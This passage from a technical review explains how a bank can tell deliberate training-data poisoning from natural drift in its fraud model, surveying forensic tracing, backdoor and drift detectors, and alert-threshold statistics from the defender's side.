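Baracaldo and colleagues also propose a version for operators with no trusted set. They split every group's records between training and evaluation, and when they test a group, they remove its records from both parts. A small simulation shows why both removals are necessary. With planted records in both parts, the poisoned model scored 82%. Removing them only from training gave a better model, but its score fell to 78% because its predictions conflicted with the planted labels in the evaluation data. When the researchers removed them from both, the score rose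 to 93%. But if two groups collude, each group's false labels stay in the evaluation data while the operator tests the other. The researchers leave this case to future work.

### From one bad prediction back to the training data

Sometimes the bank starts with a single serious mistake, such as a large fraud that the model scored as safe. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) trace such a mistake back to the training records that caused it. Like Baracaldo and colleagues, they look for groups of records, because a poisoned record usually has little effect alone. An older method that estimates each record's influence separately achieved less than 69% precision (the share of flagged records that were poisoned) and recall on one of the simpler attacks they tested.

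The method relies on a simple idea. If the bank removes innocent records, the model should remain at least as confident in the attacker's answer, because the poison now makes up more of the data. If it removes the poison, that confidence should collapse. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each training record, calculate how the model's parameters would change if the model forgot it.
2. Divide the records into two clusters with similar effects.
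3. Make the model forget one cluster through a short round of extra training, then run the bad prediction again.
4. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer, set that cluster aside as innocent and divide the rest again. Stop when no cluster can be set aside.

Step 3 uses the model's loss on the attacker's answer, which is −ln(p) if the model gives that answer probability p. In one experiment, a yellow square in a picture triggered a backdoor. The average loss was initially 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. It fell to 0.02 (about 98%) after the model forgot an innocent cluster, and rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%) after the model forgot the poison.

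Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 bad predictions in each. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. The test closest to the bank's data used 600,000 software files, each described by 2,351 numbers, and an attack that made a malware detector accept harmful programs. The method found 98.2% of the poisoned files with 99.2% precision, and took about an hour. The researchers also adapted two existing defences for comparison, but one had a precision of 2.1% and the other found nothing.

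They also tried to defeat their own method by making the poisoned images in a face-recognition dataset resemble clean ones. The attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the method's precision stayed at 95.9%. This is encouraging, but attackers who study the method for longer may find better disguises.

The method can also help decide whether poisoning caused a mistake. If forgetting either of the first two clusters weakens the wrong answer, Shan and colleagues conclude that poisoning was not the cause. They tested this on ordinary mistakes and four kinds of evasion attack across five datasets, and had no false alarms. They did not test it on mistakes caused by drift or faulty training data. If a missing file of disputes has left many frauds labelled as genuine in the training set, the method may well find those records, because they would affect the model much as deliberately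 mislabelled ones do. The bank would learn which records caused the mistake, but not whether anyone planted them.

To use the method, the bank needs the exact model that made the mistake and all of its training data. Because disputes arrive late, the bank has to keep old versions and their training sets. The model must be a neural network, since a collection of decision trees, for example, has no gradients from which to calculate the effects in step 1. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker has poisoned no more than half of the training data.

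Later work adapts the idea to other settings. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data, so an investigator can't search the training records. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes FLForensics, which traces the malicious participants instead. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, 2026) traces poisoned images by clustering their features.

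### Hashes, signatures and access logs

Drift can change the data that arrives but not the payments the bank has already stored, so any change to a stored record must come from a fault, an authorised correction or tampering.

As with the trusted sets, the bank can detect such edits by hashing each day's file when it arrives and again before training. If the two hashes differ for any of the 60 files in the training window, the bank can compare that file with a backup to find the altered records.

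The bank can't tell from a hash why the file changed, so it also needs a record of authorised changes. The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever revises a dataset add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. They also recommend a signed, append-only database, in which each correction is added as a new entry and the old one remains. This suits the bank because its labels change legitimately whenever a customer disputes a payment. The agencies advise the operator to stop the training run and audit the whole database if it fails its certificate check before training.

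The type of change also helps identify its source. If the records are the same but in a different order, storage software probably rewrote the file. If every amount in one field has changed by the same factor, an engineer may have repaired it without recording the work. If somebody changed 300 labels from fraud to genuine, all for one merchant, an innocent explanation is much harder to find, but the bank should still ask whether the merchant had successfully challenged those disputes.

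Matching hashes are evidence only that records were not edited after they were hashed, and only if an intruder could not have replaced the hashes too. They do not rule out poisoning, because three of the four ways to write data into the bank's loop need no break-in. Records planted in those ways enter normally, so their hashes are correct.

Access logs can narrow down the source further by showing which account wrote to the file and when. If the same automated job edits a file every night, the likely cause is a fault. If the file's hash has changed but the logs contain no matching entry, either the logs are incomplete or somebody deleted part of them. Keeping a copy of the logs that database administrators can't change makes deletion easier to rule out.

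### Evidence of tampering and evidence of who did it

Even strong evidence of tampering may not identify the attacker. A log shows which account made an edit, and a signature shows which key signed it, but either may be stolen. The cardholders whose accounts sent the planted payments may be victims. A merchant that benefits may know nothing about the attack, particularly if the attacker wants to shop there with stolen cards.

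An attacker may also design a bad prediction so that Shan and colleagues' method blames an innocent supplier, which they call a "false flag" attack. They say that assigning blame requires reliable records of where the data came from, and that a person should confirm the result before any lasting decision.

Even a small error rate can harm many customers. At 98.4% precision, the lowest that Shan and colleagues found in their main tests, a list of 10,000 suspect payments would include about 160 innocent ones. If each came from a different customer and the bank closed every account on the list, about 160 customers would wrongly lose their accounts.

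The bank can remove harmful records and close the route they took without knowing who sent them. To accuse an employee or end a supplier's contract, it needs evidence about people, such as who had the key that day, where they logged in from and who received the money.

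## Detectors designed to separate attacks from natural drift

Tracing a bad update to its source can take the bank weeks. A detector that could tell poisoning from drift as the data arrived would save much of that work. Several research groups have tried to build something similar, but of five such projects from 2018 to 2026, only two test poisoning. Two others test evasion, and one has no attacker.

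### Isolated records and false concepts

In a 2020 preprint that the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2023, Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish isolated false records from ones that together form a coherent pattern, or concept. They expect isolated records to cause no drift alarm. These records do harm when the world really changes, by slowing the model's adaptation or making it overreact.

An attacker can cause a false alarm by planting a false concept, such as hundreds of similar night-time purchases all labelled "genuine". If the attacker does this during a real drift and the false concept contradicts the new pattern, the model trains on contradictory examples at the same time and may not adapt at all.

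### From reconstruction error to an alarm

Korycki and Krawczyk's proposed detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns which values tend to occur together. It has one layer for a record's features (v), one for the record's label (z) and a hidden layer between them (h). The network gives each combination of values an energy, E, and a probability proportional to e^(−E). Training lowers the energy of combinations that are common in the data.

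The network becomes a drift detector in five steps:

1. It takes in a record's features and label, calculates the hidden units, and uses them to rebuild the record.
2. It measures the reconstruction error, R, which is the distance between the original record and the rebuilt one.
3. It averages R over a mini-batch of 25 to 100 records, so that one odd record can't cause an alarm.
4. It fits a straight line through the averages of recent mini-batches and takes the slope as the current trend.
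5. It applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series helps to forecast another. If the earlier trend does not help to forecast the new one, the detector signals drift.

The error in step 2 is

R = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)² )

where x and y are the features and label, and x̃ and ỹ are their rebuilt values. Suppose a genuine payment has three yes-or-no features with the values 1, 0 and 1. The network rebuilds them as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, and gives the label "genuine" a probability of 80%. The error is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.54. While payments keep following familiar patterns, the average error stays roughly level. If five mini-batches in a row average 0.30, 0.31, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.55, the slope is about 0.06 per batch, and the earlier level trend would not have predicted it.

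Since the error includes the label, the bank could not calculate it for most payments until the default labels arrived 30 days later.

### Limiting the pull of poisoned records

The basic network keeps training on the stream, so an attacker can influence it by planting records there. Once the network has learned those records, it reconstructs them well, and its reconstruction error no longer reveals them. Korycki and Krawczyk add two protections.

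One protection changes how far each mini-batch can move the network's weights. For the weight w between a feature v and a hidden unit h, the update is

w_new = w − η · (E_recon[v·h] − θ · E_data[v·h])

E_data is the average of v·h over the records in the mini-batch, E_recon is the same average over the rebuilt records, and η is the step size. In ordinary training θ is 1. The robust version calculates θ from the mini-batch losses, using an average that gives extreme values less influence. For example, nine values of 1 and one value of 11 have an ordinary average of 2, but a robust average stays close to 1.

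The other protection gives every feature a switch, g, and a model of what noise in that feature looks like. It adds two terms to the energy:

½ Σ gᵢ(vᵢ − ṽᵢ)² + ½ Σ (ṽᵢ − b̃ᵢ)² / σ̃ᵢ²

Here ṽ is the value under the noise model, which has mean b̃ and variance σ̃². When g is 0, the value counts as noise and the network does not learn from it.

Both protections react to any record that looks unusual, whatever the reason. An honest customer's first purchase of a new kind may look as unusual as a planted one, and planted payments that closely copy ordinary ones may not look unusual at all.

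### Results on twelve data streams

Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on six artificial streams and six real ones, each with between 1 million and 9.6 million records. The real streams include network intrusions, traffic from infected household devices, laboratory sensors and particle physics. The researchers added the poison themselves, in two forms:

- To imitate isolated records, they gave 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of records a randomly chosen wrong label.
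- To imitate false concepts, they inserted 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 artificial groups of 250 records.

The experiments compared the robust detector with five established drift detectors by pairing each with the same kind of decision tree and measuring the tree's accuracy. All six detectors were tuned for each stream. Under the false concepts, the tree eventually did worse than random guessing with every rival detector. With the robust detector, its accuracy did not fall sharply even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

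To sum up each detector's results, the researchers introduced a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness (RLR). If accuracy is M₀ without poison and Mₗ at poisoning level l, then

RLRₗ = (M₀ − Mₗ) / M₀

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 72% gives an RLR of 0.2. Because RLR measures a loss, lower scores should be better, but the paper ranks detectors with higher scores as better. The published scores, which go up to 0.95, also can't come from the paper's formula for combining the five levels. That formula uses weights that sum to 1 and then divides by five, so the result can't exceed 0.2. The scores may instead be the share of accuracy that remained after poisoning. They can therefore be used to rank the detectors, but their exact values are hard to interpret.

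The table gives the average score over the twelve streams, where higher is better. The best competing detector was based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test.

| Records with labels | Detector | Flipped labels | False concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Best rival | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| All | Robust Boltzmann machine | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 5% to 30% | Best rival | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 5% to 30% | Robust Boltzmann machine | 0.74 | 0.66 |

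The robust detector ranked first on every stream in all four comparisons. Its advantage is largest against false concepts and when labels are scarce, which is encouraging for a bank with few reliable labels.

The researchers also removed each protection in turn. With neither, the network averaged 0.58 on flipped labels and 0.35 on false concepts, so its design alone did not explain the result. Limiting the weight updates raised the scores to 0.71 and 0.48, while the switches raised them to 0.65 and 0.60. With both, the scores were 0.76 and 0.70. Each protection mainly helps against one kind of poisoning, so an operator who can't predict the attack would need both.

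These scores measure how well the classifier kept performing, not how often the detector missed a real drift or raised an alarm over a false one. Those errors would be hard to count for the six real streams, because their drift type is listed as "mixed" or "unknown".

### When poison is neither small nor brief

The detector relies on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that real drift becomes more and more visible as a stream continues, whereas attacks may come periodically and usually make up a small share of the records. The researchers consider equal shares of valid and poisoned records highly unlikely.

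Their false concepts fit this assumption closely. Even 100 groups of 250 records add only 25,000 records, or 2.5% of a stream of a million and about 0.3% of the largest stream. An attacker who supplied 5% of the bank's 70,000 daily payments for 90 days would plant 315,000 payments without a break, and the experiments did not test anything like this. The slow poisoning of network traffic that Rubinstein and colleagues tested also continued week after week and grew over time, much as real drift does.

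The flipped labels reach a larger share, but a fraudster would have no reason to flip them at random. Because 99.8% of the bank's payments are genuine, nearly all random flips would label genuine payments as fraud, and investigators would notice at once. An attacker who wanted the bank to miss fraud would label frauds as genuine. Mislabelling a tenth of the frauds would affect only 0.02% of all payments, far below 5%, the lowest level in the experiments.

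Real changes can also be small, brief or periodic, as with the gift-card gang, the sudden wave of fraud in the Coinbase data and holiday shopping. A detector that treats small or passing patterns as poison could keep the model from learning any of them. Many crude attacks may fit that assumption, but an attacker who knows about it can spread the attack over a longer period.

### A hidden model against evasion

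*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) uses "adversarial drift" to mean evasion, in which the attacker does not touch the training data. The attacker sends trial inputs to a trained classifier to learn what it accepts, then shapes malicious inputs to pass.

A classifier that uses every informative feature can reveal too much to such an attacker. In the paper's example, a legitimate record has the values (1, 1) and a malicious one has (0, 0). If the classifier checks both values, the attacker can learn to send (1, 1), and no later model could tell that record from a legitimate one. If it checks only the first value, the attacker learns that the first must be 1 but can't discover whether the second matters.

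Sethi and Kantardzic therefore rank the features by importance and deal them out alternately to two models. The prediction model gives the answers that outsiders see. The detection model stays hidden, and the system only records how often the two disagree. After record t, the running disagreement rate is

Dₜ = λ · Dₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · dₜ

where dₜ is 1 if the models disagree on that record and 0 if they agree. The researchers averaged over roughly 500 records, which makes λ equal to 499/500. If the rate moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, a person labels the next 500 records. The system retrains both models only if accuracy on those records has also fallen well below normal.

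The researchers simulated attacks on four datasets: artificial data, mouse movements that distinguish people from bots, phishing pages and handwritten digits. The attacker began probing after 1,000 records and attacked after 10,000. The attacker also trained its own copy of the classifier and discarded any attack records that the copy classified with uncertainty. MD3, an earlier detector that counts how many records fall where a classifier is uncertain, therefore missed all four attacks.

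The hidden model revealed all four, and the system needed labels for only 2.5% to 5% of the records. Its accuracy over the whole stream was 85% to 97%, compared with 69% to 74% for a classifier that never changed. A classifier that received every label at once reached 94% to 98%.

This is strong evidence that hiding some features can expose an attacker who has studied only the visible model. But the legitimate records in these streams never changed, so the experiments didn't test whether the method separates attacks from natural drift. A natural change, such as a popular new phone, could also make the two models disagree. The attacks were also easy to detect because half of all records were malicious. Suppose the bank's two models normally disagree on 4% of payments, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and disagree on 90% of an attacker's payments. The overall disagreement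 rate would pass the alarm level of 5.5% only if the attacker sent more than about 1.7% of all payments, over eight times the usual share of fraud. Sethi and Kantardzic propose an extension for unbalanced streams that looks for malicious examples to label among the records on which the models disagree.

Poisoning would undermine the method in two ways. First, the check after an alarm assumes correct labels. If the bank relied on its default rule, an attacker's undisputed payments would count as genuine, the prediction model's answers would appear correct, and the system would dismiss the alarm. Second, if those payments then entered the training data of both models, both would learn to accept them and would no longer disagree.

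### Backdoors and unfamiliar traffic

*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) considers an intrusion detector whose operator collects unfamiliar examples for retraining. The operator wants to keep examples that reflect natural drift and discard poisoned ones that carry a backdoor trigger.

The method adds noise to an input and observes the model's logit, or raw score, for "malicious". If the input contains a trigger, enough noise should damage the trigger and change the score sharply. The score should change less for an unfamiliar but harmless input, and least for a familiar one. The operator repeats this at several noise levels and calculates the percentage change in the average score from its value without noise.

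Yudin and colleagues tested this on network traffic from ordinary applications and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). They placed a 100-byte trigger in 5% of the harmless training examples without changing the labels. The poisoned models still classified 97% to 99.5% of ordinary test traffic correctly, but accepted as harmless 77% to 86% of malicious examples that contained the trigger. To represent drift, the researchers left one application or botnet out of training.

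When the researchers left out Gmail, the average change at a medium noise level was about 225% for inputs with the trigger, 150% for Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic, though individual examples may overlap. They found that a threshold of about 140% to 160% worked best overall. At the same noise level, that threshold would probably flag many Gmail examples, since their average lies within that range. When the new traffic came from the Tinba botnet instead, the method still detected the trigger but could not distinguish Tinba from familiar traffic.

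An earlier trigger detector, DUBIOUS, did worse and was wrong on 32% of the familiar traffic and 72% of the Gmail traffic. In a second experiment, on 152,188 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, the drift detector CADE could not reliably separate poisoned apps from malware of unfamiliar families. The noise method again showed the largest change for poisoned apps and the second largest for unfamiliar malware.

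The study represents drift as a whole application missing from the training data, which makes the problem easier. This is a change in the inputs, and the traffic models still classified most of that application's traffic correctly. The study does not test concept drift, in which the correct label for a familiar kind of traffic changes.

Despite its title, the study also starts with models that already contain the backdoor and doesn't follow them through repeated retraining. The method depends on the model having learned the trigger. At the bank, the first planted payments would reach a model with no backdoor, so damaging the trigger would have no special effect. The bank might recognise the trigger only when a later, poisoned version scored new payments. The study also used existing attacks that their designers had not adapted to this test. An attacker who knew about the test could try a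 trigger that survives the noise.

### An image attack against a natural shift

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a harmless shift with an attack, but the attack is again evasion. Its detector combines two statistics to compare a batch of incoming images with a clean reference set, using the features that an image classifier calculates internally.

The variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the spread of the reference images and the spread of the new images. For each set, the spread V is the average similarity of an image to itself minus the average similarity between different images. In the similarity measure used in the experiments, an image's similarity to itself is 1. If the average similarity between different images is 0.7 in the reference set and 0.5 in the new set, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and the variance discrepancy is (0.3 − 0.5)² =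 0.04.

The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds small random noise to each image many times, records how the image's features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two sets. Images an attacker has altered often lie close to a classifier's decision boundary, so their features may respond differently to noise.

USAD sets its alarm level by mixing the two sets, splitting them at random many times and recalculating the result each time. This limits false alarms to a chosen rate, such as 5%, if the new images come from the same distribution as the reference set, which is not the case under natural drift.

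Zhou and colleagues represented the harmless shift with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10, the classifier's original data. They generated the attack with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to an image's pixels to increase the classifier's error. Each batch held 50 images. At the usual 5% setting, the two statistics flagged 9.8% and 7.8% of the harmless batches, and both flagged every attacked batch.

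The researchers then raised the thresholds until only 1% of the harmless batches caused an alarm. The variance statistic still detected 99.93% of attacked batches, and the perturbation statistic 99.57%. These figures are for each statistic used alone, not for the combined USAD test, and they come from one classifier, one harmless shift and one attack. The researchers also set the thresholds using the harmless shift itself, so an operator would need examples of future drift to do the same.

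Every image in an attacked batch was also adversarial. Zhou and colleagues reduced that share in a separate experiment with a stronger attack. When 10% of the images were adversarial, USAD detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. At 1%, it detected only about 7% of batches even with 1,000 images, little more than its false-alarm rate. At the bank, where 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, about nine in ten batches of 50 payments would contain no fraud. The bank would test 1,400 such batches a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 14 false alarms daily.

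Zhou and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, but not in the comparison with the harmless shift. One attack tried to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's statistic low. With ten images per batch, the variance statistic's detection rate fell from 100% to 19%, while the combined test's fell only to 82%. With 50 images per batch, the combined test still caught every batch from this attack, but only 45% of batches from a different adaptive attack. The combined test is clearly harder to evade, but how much harder depends on the attack.

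USAD does not cover poisoning and does not use labels. If an attacker falsified labels without altering the inputs, neither statistic would change.

### Asking a multimodal model for the cause

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LargeMonitor*, aim to name the cause of a shift so that a continually learning image classifier can respond to it. Their system first uses a large vision model, which never trains on the stream, to turn images into features. It then measures how similar each new batch is to a memory of recent images. If Cₜ is that similarity, the system adds up the evidence of a fall:

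Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (m − Cₜ) − k)

Here m is the recent median similarity and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose m is 0.80, k is 0.01 and the alarm level is 0.12. One batch with a similarity of 0.74 raises S to only 0.05, but three in a row raise it to 0.15 and trigger the alarm.

After an alarm, a multimodal model, which takes both images and text, examines some of the most unusual new images. It chooses one of four explanations: a new class of object, a change in setting or style, corrupted data, or noise or a false alarm. The classifier then learns fastest from a new class and more slowly from a new style. When the data is corrupted, it leaves about half of the corrupted images out of its memory.

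None of these categories is an attack, and the experiments include no poisoning. The system could therefore be dangerous to use where attackers can submit data. A coherent false concept might look like a new class, and the system would then learn from it as quickly as possible. If an attacker put false labels on normal images, the multimodal model would have little evidence of the attack. An attacker can't retrain the frozen vision model through the stream, but the memory of recent images still changes with the data, so an attacker could gradually shift what counts as normal.

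The evidence that the multimodal model can diagnose the cause correctly is also thin. Yuan and colleagues list diagnostic accuracy among their measures, but they give only one successful example and no overall figure. On a sequence of ten tasks that mixed new classes, new styles and corruption, responding according to the cause raised average accuracy from 80.5% to 82.1%, but final accuracy only from 82.1% to 82.2%. They call this version an "oracle", which usually means the researchers supplied the true cause. The gain may therefore show that a correct diagnosis helps without showing that the model can make one.

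### What the experiments can tell a production team

None of the five projects tests natural drift, poisoning and an attacker who adapts to the detector in the same stream.

| Work | Poisoning? | Natural change in the test | Attacker adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korycki and Krawczyk | Yes, flipped labels and false concepts | Artificial drift and real streams | No |
| Sethi and Kantardzic | No, evasion | None | To the visible classifier, but not to the hidden model |
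| Yudin and colleagues | Yes, backdoors already in the model | Applications and malware families left out of training | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | No, evasion | One newer set of photographs | Yes, but in separate tests |
| Yuan and colleagues | No | New classes, styles and corruption | No attacker |

The most serious gap is the lack of attacks that adapt to the detector, since USAD's variance statistic missed most small batches once the attacker accounted for it. The robust Boltzmann machine might hold up better, but its results come from fixed procedures for adding poison, so they are best read as an upper limit on its performance against a determined attacker.

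Using artificial poison is understandable, since Korycki and Krawczyk point out that no real benchmarks exist for this kind of attack. A bank could partly fill the gap by replaying its own records of a past holiday season and a past wave of fraud, with each label arriving when it originally did. A team that knows how the detector works could then add poisoned payments through routes open to an outsider, such as a card and a merchant account. The bank would count how often the detector classified real changes as poison and poison as real change.

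Until a detector passes such a test, the bank can respond to its alarms by comparing the current model with a frozen one on trusted data. The bank should not let the detector discard records automatically, because the detector could throw out the first examples of a new type of fraud. The bank also should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the training data are clean.

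## Setting alert thresholds

The bank has to decide how large each monitor's reading must be before anyone acts. If the threshold is too low, staff spend their days on harmless changes and learn to ignore alarms. If it is too high, poisoned records may enter the training set for weeks. A single threshold can't avoid both problems, because some responses require far more resources than others.

### Three levels of response

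The bank can give each response its own threshold.

| Response | When the bank uses it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Record the change | A monitor moves more than chance would explain | A line in a log |
| Open an investigation | The change is large, lasts several days or shows up in two unrelated monitors | Hours or days of staff time |
| Stop automatic updates | There is a real chance that records about to enter the training set are wrong | A model that is a few days out of date |

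When the bank pauses updates, it keeps the current model in service and trains no new version until somebody has checked the data. A rollback replaces the current model with an older one. If a pause turns out to be unnecessary, the bank trains on the records that have accumulated and has lost only a few days of adaptation. An unnecessary rollback means that the bank handles today's payments with a model that may be a month out of date.

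This difference in cost justifies a difference in threshold. Let p be the probability that something is wrong, C the cost of acting without need, and L the cost of failing to act when something is wrong. Acting is cheaper on average if

p · L > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a needless pause costs €5,000 in extra fraud and training on bad records costs €45,000. The bank should then pause if p is above 10%. If a needless rollback costs €60,000 and leaving a damaged model in place costs €90,000, it should roll back only if p is above 40%.

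The bank can also pause before it knows the cause, because training on faulty data does harm too. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, poisoning caused only 5% of the abrupt changes, but faults caused another 80%. The chance that the data behind an abrupt change were bad was therefore above 85%, far over the limit for a pause. For gradual changes, the chance was about 8%, which would justify an investigation but is just under the limit for a pause.

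A pause doesn't always have to start at once. Under the default rule, today's undisputed payments won't enter the training set for 30 days, so if an alarm concerns them, the bank can investigate first. An alarm about labels or stored records doesn't allow that delay. Every pause needs a deadline for deciding what to do next. Otherwise, an attacker who learns how to set off the alarm could keep the model out of date.

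### Where the limits of 0.1 and 0.25 come from

Many teams would borrow their first two thresholds from credit scoring, where the customary PSI limits are 0.1 and 0.25. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace these limits to a text by Lewis and note that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss changes.

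Both rates depend on the number of records. If nothing has changed and the reference window is large, the PSI multiplied by the number of current records approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. For ten bins, this gives:

| Current records | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time | How often chance exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | About 35% of the time |
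| 1,000 | 0.017 | Almost never |
| 70,000 | 0.00024 | Almost never |

With a limit of 0.1, the bank would get a false alarm about every three days for a merchant with 100 payments a day. For the bank's whole daily volume, the same limit is about 400 times the PSI that chance would explain. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that gives the right limit without the chi-square formula. The analyst draws artificial records from the reference shares, calculates their PSI, repeats this many times, and sets the limit at the value that only 5% of results exceed.

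This corrects for sample size but not for harm. With 70,000 payments a day, a limit of 0.00024 would flag changes that nobody cares about, so the bank also needs a minimum size that matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss a measure that compares the largest relative change in any bin with a limit, δ, that the business chooses:

T = max |Pⱼ − qⱼ| / qⱼ

The more money an inaccurate model could lose, the smaller δ should be. The bank can set a low δ for opening an investigation and a higher one for rebuilding the model. It can also leave out bins where the model's accuracy doesn't affect any decision, such as payments that the hand-written rules block anyway. However, the measure is oversensitive to small bins. A bin that grows from 0.1% to 0.2% of payments gives a T of 1.

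Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same shift. When the share of payments above €100 rises from 20% to 30%, the PSI is 0.054, which counts as no substantial change. T is 0.5, because the upper bin has grown by half. Du Pisanie and colleagues also propose a weighted effect size, which is 0.25 here, and they recommend treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant. None of these measures accounts for the model's mistakes, so all of them would miss the gift-card gang.

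### Many features, many tests

Suppose the bank tests 200 independent features every day, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will average 200 · 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or about 60 a month, and have at least one on 87% of days. If the features are correlated, the average is still two a day, but the false alarms cluster. A dozen may occur at once after a quiet week, which looks like a real event.

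The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.01/200, or 0.005%, the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 1%, whether or not the features are independent.

The correction makes each test less sensitive. A typical test at the 1% level flags a change of about 2.6 standard errors, while the corrected test requires about 4.1. This hardly matters for common events. For the share of payments above €100 in a day's 70,000 payments, the smallest change the bank would flag rises from 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. The loss of sensitivity matters more for rare events such as fraud. A day's payments contain only about 140 frauds, so if the model normally catches half of them, its recall would have to move by 17 percentage points, instead of 11, for the bank to flag the change.

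The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, provided the tests are independent or positively related. To keep that share below 10%, the bank sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank, k, at which the p-value is at most 0.1 · k/200. It then flags the first k features. If a supplier's feed breaks and 20 features move together, the twentieth-smallest p-value only has to be 1% or less for all 20 to be flagged. The procedure suits the log and the list of possible investigations, where a few false entries do little harm.

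### Checking day after day

Repeating a test also adds false alarms. Even if the bank limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% a day, it has a 97% chance of at least one in a year, assuming the days are independent. Cumulative statistics, such as a model's error rate since release, have a similar problem because every check is another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrates this on simulated data whose distribution never changed. The paper used a standard lower bound designed to be wrong at most 10% of the time. The error rate stayed within that limit when the bound was checked once, but soon exceeded it when the bound was checked after every new observation. An operator could split the permitted error among the checks, but then each check becomes very weak. If the bank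 halves the allowance each time, the thirtieth check gets about a billionth of the total.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold at the same time with a chosen probability. The bank can then check as often as it likes. The method has five steps:

1. Choose an error measure, a tolerance and a false-alarm probability. Suppose the bank counts wrong predictions, tolerates a rise of five percentage points and accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.
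2. Test the model on labelled data from before deployment and calculate an upper bound on its true error rate. If it gets 100 of 1,000 payments wrong, the observed rate is 10% and the upper bound might be 12.5%.
3. Add the tolerance. The alarm level is then 17.5%.
4. As new labels arrive, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment.
5. Raise an alarm the first time this lower bound exceeds the alarm level.

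Suppose the true error rate rises to 25% at deployment. The lower bound might be 12% after 200 labels and 18% after 800, which triggers the alarm. If the bank obtains 20 trusted labels a day, the alarm takes 40 days. Larger increases in error are detected sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that, for a related method, the expected delay is inversely related to the size of the increase. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also treats a short delay as a goal, along with controlling false alarms.

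In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested an image classifier on handwritten digits distorted in several ways, with an alarm set for a rise in error of more than ten percentage points. The only distortion that consistently triggered the alarm was moving the digit within the image, which is arguably the mildest to a human eye. The appearance of a change is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms the model's accuracy.

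The method needs correct labels, so the bank should not run it on default labels that an attacker can influence. It also reacts slowly to a late change, because it uses the average since deployment. If the error rate is 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 17.5%. The bank can avoid this by starting a new test every day. If each test has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 100 days.

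This method monitors one fixed model, but the bank replaces its model daily. The bank could apply the same kind of bound to the difference in error between its current and frozen models on the same trusted payments. An alarm would be evidence of a harmful update and a good reason to stop further updates. Podkopaev and Ramdas did not test this use.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) tests whether the data have changed at all. The method works like a gambler starting with €1 and betting that new examples will look strange. Each example gets a p-value, which is lower the stranger the example is compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A bet on low values multiplies the gambler's money by 1 − (p − 0.5), which is 1.4 if p is 0.1 and 0.6 if p is 0.9.

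No betting strategy makes money on average while the data stay the same, so the chance of ever reaching €100 is at most 1%. If a change pushes every p-value down to 0.1, the gambler reaches €100 after 14 examples. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red wines. With their most sensitive measure of prediction error, the median delay before an alarm was between 55 and 156 wines, depending on the type of model. A version that ignored the labels took 29.

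During a long period without change, the gambler loses almost everything and then takes a long time to recover when the data change. Vovk and colleagues therefore add a procedure called CUSUM, which raises an alarm if the gambler's money has grown by a large enough factor since any earlier moment. In their simulations, a factor of 400,000 kept the chance of a false alarm below 1% over a million observations. The bank handles a million payments in about two weeks, so it would need to raise the factor or test only a sample.

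Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a test also raises alarms over harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by reweighting the earlier examples to match a mild change in the inputs, and adds a second test on the inputs alone. In the paper's example, a hospital model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If somewhat more young adults arrive, the system adapts without an alarm. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the main test raises an alarm but the input test does not, which points to concept drift. If the patients are much older than any in the training data, both tests react.

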